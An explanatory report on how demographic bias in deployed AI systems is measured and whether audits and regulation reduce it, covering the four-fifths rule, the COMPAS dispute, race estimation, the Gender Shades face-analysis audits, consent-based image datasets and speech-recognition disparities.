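# Measured bias in deployed AI systems, and whether audits and regulation reduce it

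## What bias in a deployed AI system means and how it is measured

Most auditors use "bias" to mean a disparity, which is a measured difference between demographic groups in an AI system's errors, decisions or effects. A face-recognition system that misidentifies Black women more often than white men has a disparity, and so does a hiring tool that recommends a larger share of men than of women. This definition does not specify why the difference exists or whether it is unlawful or unjust, and people who agree on the measurements often disagree on these questions.

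Over the past decade, researchers, journalists and public bodies have measured disparities in systems that recognise faces, deliver ads, screen job applicants, rank patients and flag welfare claims. Some companies retrained their models in response. Governments brought lawsuits and passed laws, and a small auditing industry developed. Whether any of this reduces bias has to be tested, and the result can depend on which disparity someone measures and whose data they use.

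### From the test set to real use

A deployed system is one that an organisation uses on real people. Most such systems produce a score, and somebody sets a threshold above which it counts as a match, a flag or a recommendation. Before release, developers usually run the model on a test set, a fixed collection of examples with known answers, and compare its errors across groups. The results apply to those examples at that threshold, and the errors in real use can be quite different.

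Customers often choose the threshold themselves. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied pymetrics, a company that assessed job applicants through online games and gave each a score between 0 and 1. The standard threshold was 0.5, but some customers split the recommended applicants into two tiers, and another option sorted applicants into five. Two groups' scores can be similar near the middle of the scale but far apart at the top, so a customer with a high threshold may produce a disparity that a customer using the same model with a lower threshold does not.

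The people and images a system handles in use can also differ from those in its tests. A model that treats groups alike among applicants to a bank may not do so among applicants to a warehouse, and a face matcher tested on well-lit portraits will have to work with blurred street footage. Human reviewers may correct the system's errors, add their own, or never check its output. At pymetrics each position drew 2,404 applications on average, too many to read by hand, which is why Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as a rejection. Groves (2024) warns in *Code & conduct*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, that a system can appear fair in laboratory tests and still discriminate through the way people use it. Vendors also update their software, so a finding about one version may not hold for the version running six months later.

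### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

When a system allocates something people want, such as job interviews, the simplest measure is the selection rate, which is the share of a group's members who receive the favourable decision. The impact ratio compares selection rates between groups.

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the group with the highest rate

A ratio of 1 means equal rates. The usual benchmark is 0.8, known as the four-fifths rule. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces employment-discrimination law, adopted with other federal agencies in 1978. In the codified text, the EEOC (2024) generally regards a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a disparity in selection large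 enough to call for scrutiny. An employer whose procedure has adverse impact must justify it, normally by showing that the procedure predicts job performance.

In the EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the Guidelines, the agencies call the number a "rule of thumb", not a legal definition, and give cases where it fails. An employer who picks 3 of 20 men and 1 of 10 women has an impact ratio of 0.67, but four hires are too few for that to mean much. When a system selects nearly everyone, the ratio can also stay close to 1 despite a large relative difference in rejection rates. Suppose a rule against arrest records disqualifies 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of other white applicants. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, a ratio of 0.94, yet Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be rejected, and on large numbers the agencies would find adverse impact.

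For this reason auditors pair the ratio with a test of statistical significance, which asks how easily chance alone could have produced the gap. The common choice is the two-proportion z-test. Call the two groups' selection rates a and b, their numbers of applicants m and n, and the selection rate of both groups taken together q. Then

z = (a − b) ÷ √[ q(1 − q)(1/m + 1/n) ]

The denominator of z is the size of gap that chance typically produces when the true rates are equal, and it shrinks as the sample grows. A z of 1.96 or more in either direction would occur by chance only about 5% of the time. Bommasani and colleagues count adverse impact only when the ratio is under 0.8 and z is at least 1.96. The Guidelines are less strict. The agencies rely on the ratio because even a large real difference can miss significance in a small sample, and they use the test when an employer makes many selections.

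The standard method can miss bias against subgroups defined by both race and sex. The agencies compare men with women, and racial groups with one another, but they do not require a comparison of Black women with white men. They assumed that a neutral procedure with no adverse impact by race or by sex is unlikely to have one against a subgroup, but a tool could satisfy both comparisons and still reject Black women at an unusually high rate.

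The rule's official standing is now in doubt. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which interprets the law for the US executive branch, advised the EEOC that the Guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal statute against employment discrimination. The Justice Department said the Guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race. The EEOC intends to rescind them. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) gives January 2027 as the planned effective date, and according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effect, even without intent, is part of the statute itself, and private plaintiffs can still sue under it. New York City's audit law for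 hiring tools separately requires the impact ratio.

### How pooling hides a disparity

An auditor must also decide which results to combine. In the table, an employer uses the same vendor's software to fill two jobs, and the last row adds the results for both jobs together.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio | z (size) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 0.67 | 5.2 |
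| Job 2 | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 440 of 800 (55%) | 0.91 | 2.1 |
| Both jobs pooled | 1,100 of 2,000 (55%) | 520 of 1,000 (52%) | 0.95 | 1.6 |

Job 1 fails both tests, with a ratio far below 0.8 and a z of 5.2, which chance would almost never produce. In job 2 the gap is against group A, but it is too small to matter under the four-fifths rule. The pooled figures pass both tests because four in five of group B's applicants applied for job 2, where they did slightly better than group A. That higher selection rate does not help the 200 group B applicants who applied for job 1.

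Pooling can also create a disparity that doesn't exist in any single job. If one group applies mostly for jobs with few openings, its overall selection rate will be lower even when both groups are selected at equal rates within every job. Assessing impact separately for each job, as the Guidelines do, avoids both errors. When Bommasani and colleagues analyzed pymetrics's records this way, they found adverse impact that the company's own pooled analysis had not shown.

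When each job is analyzed separately, each test covers fewer applicants and is more likely to miss a real disparity. An auditor who tests hundreds of jobs will also see some exceed the 1.96 threshold by chance. To address these problems, Bommasani and colleagues excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race, and reported a second set of results corrected for the number of tests.

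### Error rates, calibration and the COMPAS dispute

Selection rates carry no information about accuracy. In hiring that is hard to remedy, since an employer rarely learns how the people it rejected would have performed. Elsewhere the truth comes out later, or someone can check it, and an auditor can count mistakes. A false positive is a case the system flags or matches wrongly; a false negative is one it wrongly misses. The rates take different denominators:

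false positive rate = people wrongly flagged ÷ everyone who should not have been flagged

false negative rate = people wrongly missed ÷ everyone who should have been flagged

Calculating these measures separately for each group shows which groups the system's mistakes affect most. Other measures compare outcomes among people who received the same output from the system. A score is calibrated across groups if, among people with the same score, such as 7, the same proportion in each group turn out to be true cases. Predictive parity applies the same test to a yes-or-no flag, requiring that the same share of flagged people in each group turn out to be true cases. Statisticians call that share the positive predictive value (PPV).

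In general, no system can meet all of these fairness conditions, a fact that became widely known through a dispute over COMPAS, a criminal-justice tool made by the company Northpointe. COMPAS rates defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters at the news organisation ProPublica obtained two years of scores through a public-records request and matched them to later criminal records by name and date of birth. They grouped medium and high scores as "higher risk" and looked for a new arrest within two years.

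Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* (equivant is the brand that now covers Northpointe's products) rejected that conclusion and argued from predictive parity. In ProPublica's own figures, 63% of Black and 59% of white defendants rated higher risk went on to reoffend, so the label was about equally predictive for both groups.

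Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides were looking at the same fact. The argument needs only arithmetic. Let p be a group's base rate, the proportion of its members who reoffend. Out of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool catches a share (1 − FNR) of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. Those are the true positives. For every true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives, by the definition of PPV. Dividing the false positives by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate, FPR:

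FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If PPV and FNR are equal across two groups, everything on the right is the same except p/(1 − p), so if the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ too. In the Broward data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If a tool had a PPV of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% for both groups, its false positive rate would be about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. However the tool is designed, all three measures can be equal across the groups only if the base rates match or the tool makes no mistakes. Chouldechova also cites Kleinberg and colleagues, who proved that calibration conflicts in the same way with equal average scores across groups for non-reoffenders and for reoffenders.

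The theorem implies that somebody has to choose which inequality to accept, not that COMPAS is fair. That choice should depend on how the score affects people. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives people with a high-risk rating a harsher penalty. The average difference in penalty between two groups is the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in how often the groups receive that rating. If a higher-risk score meant ten more days in jail, then among defendants who would never have reoffended, Black defendants would serve about two days more, on average, than white defendants. If the score instead gave people access to a support programme, the same false positives would benefit them.

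Changing the threshold would not have settled the dispute either. Some critics thought ProPublica's cut-off was too low. At that cut-off, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to be falsely flagged. When ProPublica counted only "high" scores, they were three times as likely.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the reporters had made a mistake in assembling the dataset, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The base rates and predictive values quoted above are therefore too high, but the correction hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates on which ProPublica built its case. A deeper problem is that the records use arrests as a proxy for crimes. If the police arrest Black residents more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and even a tool perfectly calibrated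 to the arrest records would reflect that skew.

### When nobody recorded the applicants' race

An auditor needs to know which group each person belongs to in order to compute any group measure, but often nobody has recorded this. At pymetrics, race was missing for 59.8% of applicants, and employers decided whether the company could ask for it.

Missing answers can hide a disparity even when they are missing at random. If only one applicant in ten for job 1 above had reported a race, the ratio would still be about 0.67, but z would fall from 5.2 to about 1.6 and the disparity would no longer count as significant. Answers that go missing in a pattern are worse because they also distort the ratio. Suppose everyone in group A answers, while in group B half of the 80 selected applicants and a third of the 120 rejected ones answer. Group B's selection rate then appears to be 50% instead of 40%,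 which raises the ratio to 0.83, and job 1 passes.

The Guidelines give employers some reason to keep records, because they allow agencies to infer adverse impact from missing data if the employer also employs fewer members of a group than the labour market would suggest. The EEOC plans to drop the duty to keep such records. It has also voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report the race and sex of their workers each year, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). Those reports covered only employees, so they could not show how a screening tool treated applicants, but they gave the agency a starting point for investigations.

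The usual workaround is to estimate race. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed for health-care data and which US regulators later applied to lending, combines two clues. Census tables give the racial make-up of people with a given surname, and also the make-up of each small neighbourhood. Bayes' rule joins them:

P(race | surname, address) is proportional to P(race | surname) × P(address | race)

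Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname are white and 40% are Black, ignoring other groups for simplicity. The applicant lives in a neighbourhood that is home to one in 10,000 of the country's Black residents and one in 50,000 of its white residents. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood figures gives a weight of 0.4 × 1/10,000 for Black and 0.6 × 1/50,000 for white. The ratio is 10 to 3, so the estimated probability that the applicant is Black is 10/13, or about 77%.

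The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to neighbourhood. It identifies people with distinctive surnames, such as many Hispanic and Asian Americans, better than it distinguishes Black from white Americans, who share many surnames. To tell Black and white Americans apart, it relies heavily on address and tends to misclassify Black people in mostly white suburbs. Name changes at marriage cause further errors.

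If these errors are unrelated to the decisions, they blur the groups together and make the system look fairer than it is. Suppose the true selection rates are 60% and 40%, and a quarter of each estimated group belongs to the other. The auditor then sees 55% and 45%, the impact ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.82, and the tool passes. But the errors usually are related to the decisions, because address correlates with income and schooling, and the estimate can then be too high or too low. An auditor can reduce the error, but not eliminate it, by counting the applicant above as 0.77 of a Black applicant and 0.23 of a white one instead of assigning a single label. BISG is more defensible for a rough estimate over thousands of people than for a verdict on one job with a ratio near 0.8, and it cannot establish any individual's race.

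### Who conducts the audit

A bias audit evaluates a system for disparities. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, also require that the auditors be separate from the engineers who built the system. They call auditors internal if they have a contract with the organisation under audit, and external if they don't. A consultancy the company hires is therefore internal, even if the company announces an independent review. Groves calls the same arrangement a second-party audit. For judging a result, knowing who chose the data and who can see the findings is more useful than these labels.

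| Kind of audit | Who chooses the data | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's own | The owner | The owner, who may publish some of it |
| Paid, by a hired firm | Mostly the owner, who controls access | The owner, who usually decides on publication |
| Required by law | The law may fix the metric; the owner often still supplies the data | Whoever the law names: a regulator, applicants or the public |
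| Outside, without the owner's help | The auditor, from whatever is obtainable | Anyone, once the auditor publishes |

A system's owner has the best data for measuring its bias but also an obvious interest in the result. A hired firm depends on its client for both its fee and its access. A legal mandate does not necessarily change that, since the audited company often selects and pays the auditor. Auditors told Groves that getting data was their greatest obstacle, even under a law that required the audit.

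Outside auditors can publish what they like but must work from what they can find. Birhane and colleagues note that they may also face corporate retaliation and attacks on their methods. No company could suppress ProPublica's study, but its reporters had to link records by name and birth date, with an error in 3.75% of the cases they checked. Some arrangements fall between the types. Bommasani and colleagues used pymetrics's internal records under an agreement that gave the company no power to edit or veto the research. Such an arrangement is rare and about as good as an auditor can hope for.

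### Four levels of effect

"The audit worked" can mean several things, and an advocate and a vendor may both say it of the same case while meaning different ones. Ten well-documented cases, from commercial face analysis to welfare-fraud scoring, become comparable once they are placed on a single scale:

1. A finding is published.
2. The system is changed.
3. The measured disparity falls.
4. The people affected are better off.

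Much audit work ends once the findings are published. Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, regulators, law firms and others, and concluded that only a subset led to the accountability the auditors wanted, such as a redesign, a recall or a ban. Groves likewise notes that developers do not necessarily act on audit findings.

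Announcing a change to a system is easier than proving that the change reduced the disparity. New training data may reduce one group's errors at the threshold the developer tested but not at the threshold the customer uses. To prove a reduction, someone has to repeat the original measurement after the change, with the same metric and comparable people. Withdrawing the system ends its disparity, but the caseworkers or recruiters who take over may be no more even-handed, and often nobody measures the disparity in their decisions.

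Reducing a disparity does not necessarily help anyone. In job 1 above, the employer could raise the impact ratio from 0.67 to 0.83 by cutting group A's selections from 600 to 480 and keeping group B's at 80. The tool would then pass the four-fifths rule, but 120 fewer people would be selected from group A and no more from group B. Showing that people are better off requires records from outside the software, such as who got the job, the treatment or the benefit payment, and who was wrongfully arrested. Even if people are better off, the audit may not be the cause, since the whole industry's technology may have been improving anyway. Testing for that requires a comparison with similar unaudited systems.

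## Commercial face analysis after the Gender Shades audit

In 2017 Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++, each sold developers a service that labelled the face in a photograph as male or female. This task, called gender classification, is a form of facial analysis, which estimates attributes such as age or whether someone is smiling. Facial analysis is different from face recognition, which matches one image of a face with another.

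*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) measured how often each service mislabelled people of different sexes and skin types. A follow-up study repeated the test about fifteen months later and added two companies that the first study had not named. The two studies therefore allow a before-and-after comparison, with the added companies as a rough comparison group.

### The test on parliamentarians' portraits

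When Buolamwini and Gebru labelled two existing test sets by skin type, lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other. They built a replacement, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Women held a large share of the seats in these parliaments, and the portraits were public.

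A surgical dermatologist gave each face its final label on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skin into six types by risk of sunburn and skin cancer. Buolamwini and Gebru counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. They preferred skin type to race because racial categories differ between countries and include people who look very different. They inferred each person's sex from names, titles and the photograph, and used only two labels because the products did. Of the faces, 21.3% were darker women, 25.0% darker men, 23.3% lighter women and 30.3% lighter men.

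Overall error rates ranged from 6.3% for Microsoft to 12.1% for IBM. No service mislabelled more than 0.8% of lighter men, but the error rates for darker women were 20.8% at Microsoft, 34.5% at Face++ and 34.7% at IBM. Comparing only women with men, or only darker with lighter faces, would have understated the problem, because IBM's error rate was 20.3% for all women and 22.4% for all darker faces. According to MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, two of the services were wrong almost 47% of the time for women with the darkest skin type, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

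Image quality is unlikely to be the main cause of the higher error rates for darker women, although the European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose. Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and included both lighter and darker people, though only about 27 lighter women. The error rates for darker women were still 23.8% at Microsoft, 33.1% at IBM and 36.0% at Face++, and Microsoft mislabelled nobody else. Skin colour itself may not be the cause either. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may be correlated with facial shapes or gender presentation that were rare in the training data.

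### Private notice, then publication

Buolamwini sent the results to the three companies in December 2017, in a version of the paper that did not name them. About seven weeks later, *The New York Times* reported the results and named the companies. The procedure came from software security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately, gives it time to fix the flaw and then publishes. Naming several competitors at once added commercial pressure, because none of them wanted to be the last to improve.

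This outside audit needed only the access that any developer could buy from the companies. But Gebru, who had done the work at Stanford, had joined Microsoft Research by the time the paper appeared.

IBM released a new version of its service 66 days after the December notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini ran the same portraits through all three services again on 21 August 2018, and also through the services of Amazon and Kairos, a small face-analysis company. The table gives the share of faces each service mislabelled.

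| Service | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | Lighter men, 2017 | Lighter men, 2018 | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 0.0% | not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 0.0% | not tested | 6.6% |

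On these images, the disparity fell at all three named companies. Microsoft and Face++ nearly eliminated it, while IBM halved it but still mislabelled about one in six darker-skinned women. Amazon and Kairos had disparities similar to those of the named companies in 2017.

The figures leave out faces that a service failed to detect, so missing darker faces does not worsen a product's results. This kind of failure was part of what led Buolamwini to the subject. She recounts in MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* that when she ran her own picture through several demonstrations, two found no face and two got her gender wrong.

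### What Microsoft and IBM changed

Microsoft announced its new version in June 2018. Its engineers had expanded and revised the training and test data, begun collecting more images with attention to skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier. The company said it had reduced errors for darker-skinned people by "up to 20 times". In the retest, the error rate for darker-skinned women was about 14 times lower, so the claim was roughly right.

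Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson AI system, told MIT News that the new model used half a million images with "balanced types" and a different neural network. Neither company released enough detail for outsiders to work out how much of the gain came from the data.

IBM also reconstructed the benchmark and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker women, a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini found. The rates differed largely because IBM counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%, while the audit accepted whichever label had the higher score. *Note to Press* (2019), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, cites IBM's lower figure as evidence that the research exaggerated the problem.

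### Amazon's objections

Amazon made the same complaint about thresholds. The day after the January 2019 coverage, Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), replied in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. Rekognition, Amazon's image-analysis service, attaches a confidence score to each answer, and Wood argued that accuracy means little unless the tester states the threshold. He also objected that the study had tested an outdated version and had used gender classification to criticise face recognition, which relies on different technology and training data.

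Wood is right that labelling gender and matching faces are different tasks. An error rate of 31% in labelling women's gender does not mean that police searches misidentify 31% of women, and some news coverage did not make this clear. Buolamwini replied that any system that analyses faces needs testing for bias, and that police can use gender labels to narrow a search, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) later found racial disparities in face matching, but it had to measure them directly.

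The threshold objection is weaker than it sounds, because a high threshold reduces errors by withholding low-confidence answers, and those are unevenly spread across groups. In 2017, IBM's confidence scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned faces but fell as low as about 0.75 for darker-skinned women. If a service mislabels 30 of 100 darker-skinned women, and a 99% threshold discards 40 answers, 25 of them wrong, the error rate among the remaining answers is 5 in 60, or about 8%. But 40 of the women now get no answer, while nearly all lighter-skinned men still get one. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the customer does when the service gives no answer.

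Customers may not apply the confidence threshold. An Oregon sheriff's office that used Rekognition told the news site Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold". The office later added that it treated matches only as leads and that officers made the decisions.

Amazon released a major update in November 2018, after the August test of the older version but before publication. AWS ran the new version on 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in accuracy. Buolamwini replied that Amazon had said too little about the images for anyone to assess the result, and asked how many customers had moved to the new version.

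### Did the audit cause the improvement?

Raji and Buolamwini conclude that the audit motivated the named companies to act, but acknowledge that nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they cannot say how fast the unnamed companies were improving. Amazon's 31% error rate for darker women may have been unchanged since then, or it may have fallen from a higher rate, such as 50%.

Two companies would be too few for a good comparison group even with earlier figures, and Raji and Buolamwini did not pick them at random. They added Amazon because police forces used its software, and Kairos because it had engaged publicly with the first study. That engagement makes Kairos a poor stand-in for a company the audit never reached.

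IBM's account is also evidence against a simple causal link between the audit and the improvements. In its reply to the 2018 paper, IBM said it had been working on the new version for nine months, which puts the start in spring 2017, well before it received the results. Puri said the model "isn't specifically a response to her paper", although IBM used a version of the benchmark to check it. Microsoft also replied that it had already taken steps to improve accuracy.

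Accuracy improved most for darker women, but this doesn't show whether engineers had set out to fix the published problem. Darker women had accounted for between 61% and 72% of all errors, and lighter men had almost no errors left to remove, so any general improvement in the software would also have shown up mainly among darker women.

Amazon's timetable also casts doubt on whether public naming prompted the companies to improve their systems. Buolamwini sent Amazon preliminary results in mid-2018, got no reply and found no improvement when she retested a couple of months later, according to SBS's *Amazon is pushing facial technology that a study says could be biased*, a reprint of a *New York Times* article. This is only weak evidence that a private letter achieves little, because Microsoft and Face++ had needed about six months after their own notice to update their systems. Amazon's November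 update came roughly five months after the letter and before the press had reported its results, so the company may have been responding to the letter or following its normal release schedule.

The audit probably influenced Microsoft, whose announcement addressed the published criticism and linked to the Gender Shades project. The evidence that it influenced IBM is weaker, and Face++ had not replied to Buolamwini when the first study came out.

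### Retesting on a known benchmark

A company that knows the test images can overfit its software to them, so that it does well on those images without improving much on other faces. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledged that this might have happened with the new versions. They had not given the benchmark to any company between the two tests, but the portraits were on government websites and the 2018 paper described how to collect them, which is how IBM was able to build its own copy.

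*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) reports an October 2019 audit that used a different set of faces, with photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the four subgroups. It tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, which no earlier audit had covered. The gap in gender-classification accuracy between the best and worst subgroups was 0.25 percentage points at Microsoft, 0.50 at Amazon and 19.10 at Clarifai. Microsoft's improvement was therefore not confined to the parliamentary portraits, and Amazon's gap was much smaller than in August 2018.

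All three companies also sold a feature that names celebrities. Microsoft's identified the people in this test 98.7% of the time, so its training data may well have included pictures of them. That alone cannot explain the small gaps, however, because Clarifai's naming feature was right 95% of the time and its gender classifier did badly.

Clarifai's large gender gap fits the idea that audits make companies improve, but Clarifai is only one company, and the gap may reflect a generally poorer product. Its software was 56% accurate at judging whether someone was smiling, compared with 80% for Microsoft and 94% for Amazon, and none of the three had faced a public audit on that task.

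The audited companies look worse on age estimation. Raji and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was within eight years, and found gaps of about 29 points at both Microsoft and Amazon, with the lowest accuracy for darker-skinned women. Clarifai's gap was smaller, at 11 points, but its estimates were poor for everyone. Raji and colleagues suggest that companies may fix only the task an auditor has publicised. That is plausible, but there is no earlier measurement to show whether the age gap had also been shrinking.

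### From correction to withdrawal

None of these studies followed what customers did with the labels, so none measured whether the people in the photographs were better off. Raji and colleagues doubt that a more accurate gender classifier is a benefit, because it can reinforce stereotypes even when its labels are correct, and it has no correct label for people who are neither male nor female. Buolamwini argued more broadly in her June 2018 letter to Amazon, quoted by FedScoop, that even flawless software would not reduce the potential for abuse when police use it.

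Some of the companies later withdrew products they had improved. In June 2020, during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd, IBM left the market for face recognition and analysis. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to Congress that the company opposed using such technology for mass surveillance and racial profiling. Quartz's *Why IBM abandoned its facial recognition program* (2020) traces the decision to Gender Shades, but the protests more directly explain its timing. Amazon paused police use of its face recognition for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until a federal law regulated it.

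Microsoft went further and set 2023 as the date for retiring gender classification, according to *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* from the Algorithmic Justice League, the advocacy group Buolamwini founded. Microsoft said it would no longer support a general-purpose system that "purports to infer" gender, age or emotional states, among other attributes. By then its classifier had almost no measured disparity between the four subgroups, so error rates were probably not the reason. Amazon's pause did not cover facial analysis, and in July 2021 developers could still request the full set of facial attributes from Rekognition.

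The Amazon figures from October 2019 describe software that is now seven years old, and those for Face++ and Kairos are a year older. Repeating the original test has also become harder. The Algorithmic Justice League no longer distributes the parliamentary portraits, because European data-protection law now covers many of them. It has promised to release the services' original responses instead, which would let researchers recheck the 2017 results but not test current products on the same faces.

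## Collecting more varied faces and voices for training and testing

Microsoft retrained its gender classifier on more varied images because a model tends to make more mistakes on people who resemble few of its training examples. A test set that lacks the same people will not reveal those mistakes. Microsoft's case cannot show how much the new data helped, but later work on faces and speech suggests that missing data explains part of the disparity and that some of it remains even with better data.

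### IBM's million Flickr photographs

In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a set of about one million photographs meant to help researchers build and test fairer face analysis. IBM's team took the images from YFCC-100M, a public collection of Flickr photographs, and coded each face in ten ways, from the distances between facial features to age and gender. *Diversity in Faces* (2019) acknowledged that Flickr's users were a skewed group. Software did most of the labelling, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of such collections. That is a weakness in a set meant to expose bias, because software that misjudges women's gender more often than men's will also mislabel women's photographs more often.

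Nobody had asked the people in the pictures for permission to measure their faces. The photographers had shared their work under Creative Commons licences, but those cover copyright, and a photographer cannot consent to face measurement for someone else. In 2020 Illinois residents sued IBM under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires a company to get written consent before scanning someone's face geometry. They also sued Microsoft and Amazon, which had obtained copies of the dataset. A federal judge ruled for Microsoft and Amazon in 2022, finding that the conduct at issue had not taken place in Illinois.

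### What a consent-based test set costs

Sony's AI research division tried to collect varied images of people with their permission. Its Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, or FHIBE, contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) compares it with 27 earlier image sets that researchers had used to test for bias. Only four of the 27 included any mention of consent, and their makers had withdrawn seven.

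Sony's contributors signed a form explaining how others would use their images and biometric data. The median payment was 12 times the local minimum wage for the estimated time. Contributors can withdraw at any time and keep the money, and Sony has promised to replace any data they withdraw. They also reported their own pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, whereas most earlier datasets relied on someone guessing from the photograph. About 45% of the images come from Africa and 4% from Europe.

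Sony paid its suppliers nearly $308,500 for 28,703 images and rejected almost two thirds of them. It therefore spent about $30 on each image it kept, or about $74 including legal work, quality control and the data platform. Neither figure includes the time of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project. At $30 each, a collection the size of IBM's would cost $30 million. FHIBE is a test set, and Xiang and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to collect training data this way at the scale that large models need.

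Suppliers offer higher pay to people from groups that are hard to recruit, which gives others a reason to pose as members of those groups or submit photographs of someone else. Sony removed 3,848 images because it suspected that the sender was not the person shown.

### Causes that a head count misses

FHIBE records details such as hairstyle, pose and lighting, which let Xiang and colleagues look for the causes of disparities. They tested three face-verification models, which judge whether two photographs show the same person, and all three were less accurate for people who use the pronoun "she". They traced the difference to hairstyles, which varied more from photograph to photograph in this group. Making a model ignore hair might therefore improve it more than collecting many more women's faces.

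Software that detects people in images was more accurate for those with darker skin on FHIBE, but more accurate for those with lighter skin on another test set, FACET. Part of the reason was how much of the body was visible. When the researchers kept only images with a largely unobstructed view of the person, one detector's accuracy no longer differed significantly by skin tone. An auditor with only one of these sets and no record of pose could have reported a racial disparity in either direction, depending on the set.

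FHIBE probably understates errors in real use, because its subjects tend to stand close to the camera and in the middle of the frame, and many models did better on it than on images scraped from the web. Xiang and colleagues found the largest disparities between groups defined by several traits at once, but FHIBE has few images of each such group. Splitting people by pronoun, age, ancestry and skin tone together gives 1,234 groups, with a median of nine images each.

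Experiments on training data are consistent with the hairstyle result. Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020), in *How Does Gender Balance in Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, trained face matchers 42 times on sets with different proportions of men and women. Training on equal numbers of men and women did not make the matchers equally accurate for both. If changes in hair or make-up between photographs make women harder to match, balancing the numbers does not remove that difficulty.

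### The 2020 test of five speech recognisers

Speech recognition turns recorded speech into text, and its standard measure is the word error rate. A tester compares the machine's transcript with a human one and counts the words the machine got wrong (substitutions, S), left out (deletions, D) and added (insertions, I). With N words in the human transcript,

word error rate = (S + D + I) ÷ N

If a speaker says "she put the red bag by the door" and the machine writes "she put a red bag by door now", the machine has replaced the first "the" with "a", dropped the second "the" and added "now". That is three errors in eight spoken words, so the error rate is 3/8, or about 0.38.

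Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They used 2,141 short clips from each group, matched by speaker age, speaker gender and clip length. The average word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Microsoft had the lowest rates, at 0.27 and 0.15, and Apple the highest, at 0.45 and 0.23. Black men had the highest average error rate, at 0.41.

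Average error rates understate the practical difference. If a transcript with half its words wrong is useless, 23% of the Black speakers' clips produced useless transcripts, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers' clips. The Black speakers' rate of useless transcripts was about 14 times the white speakers' rate, while their average error rate was about twice as high.

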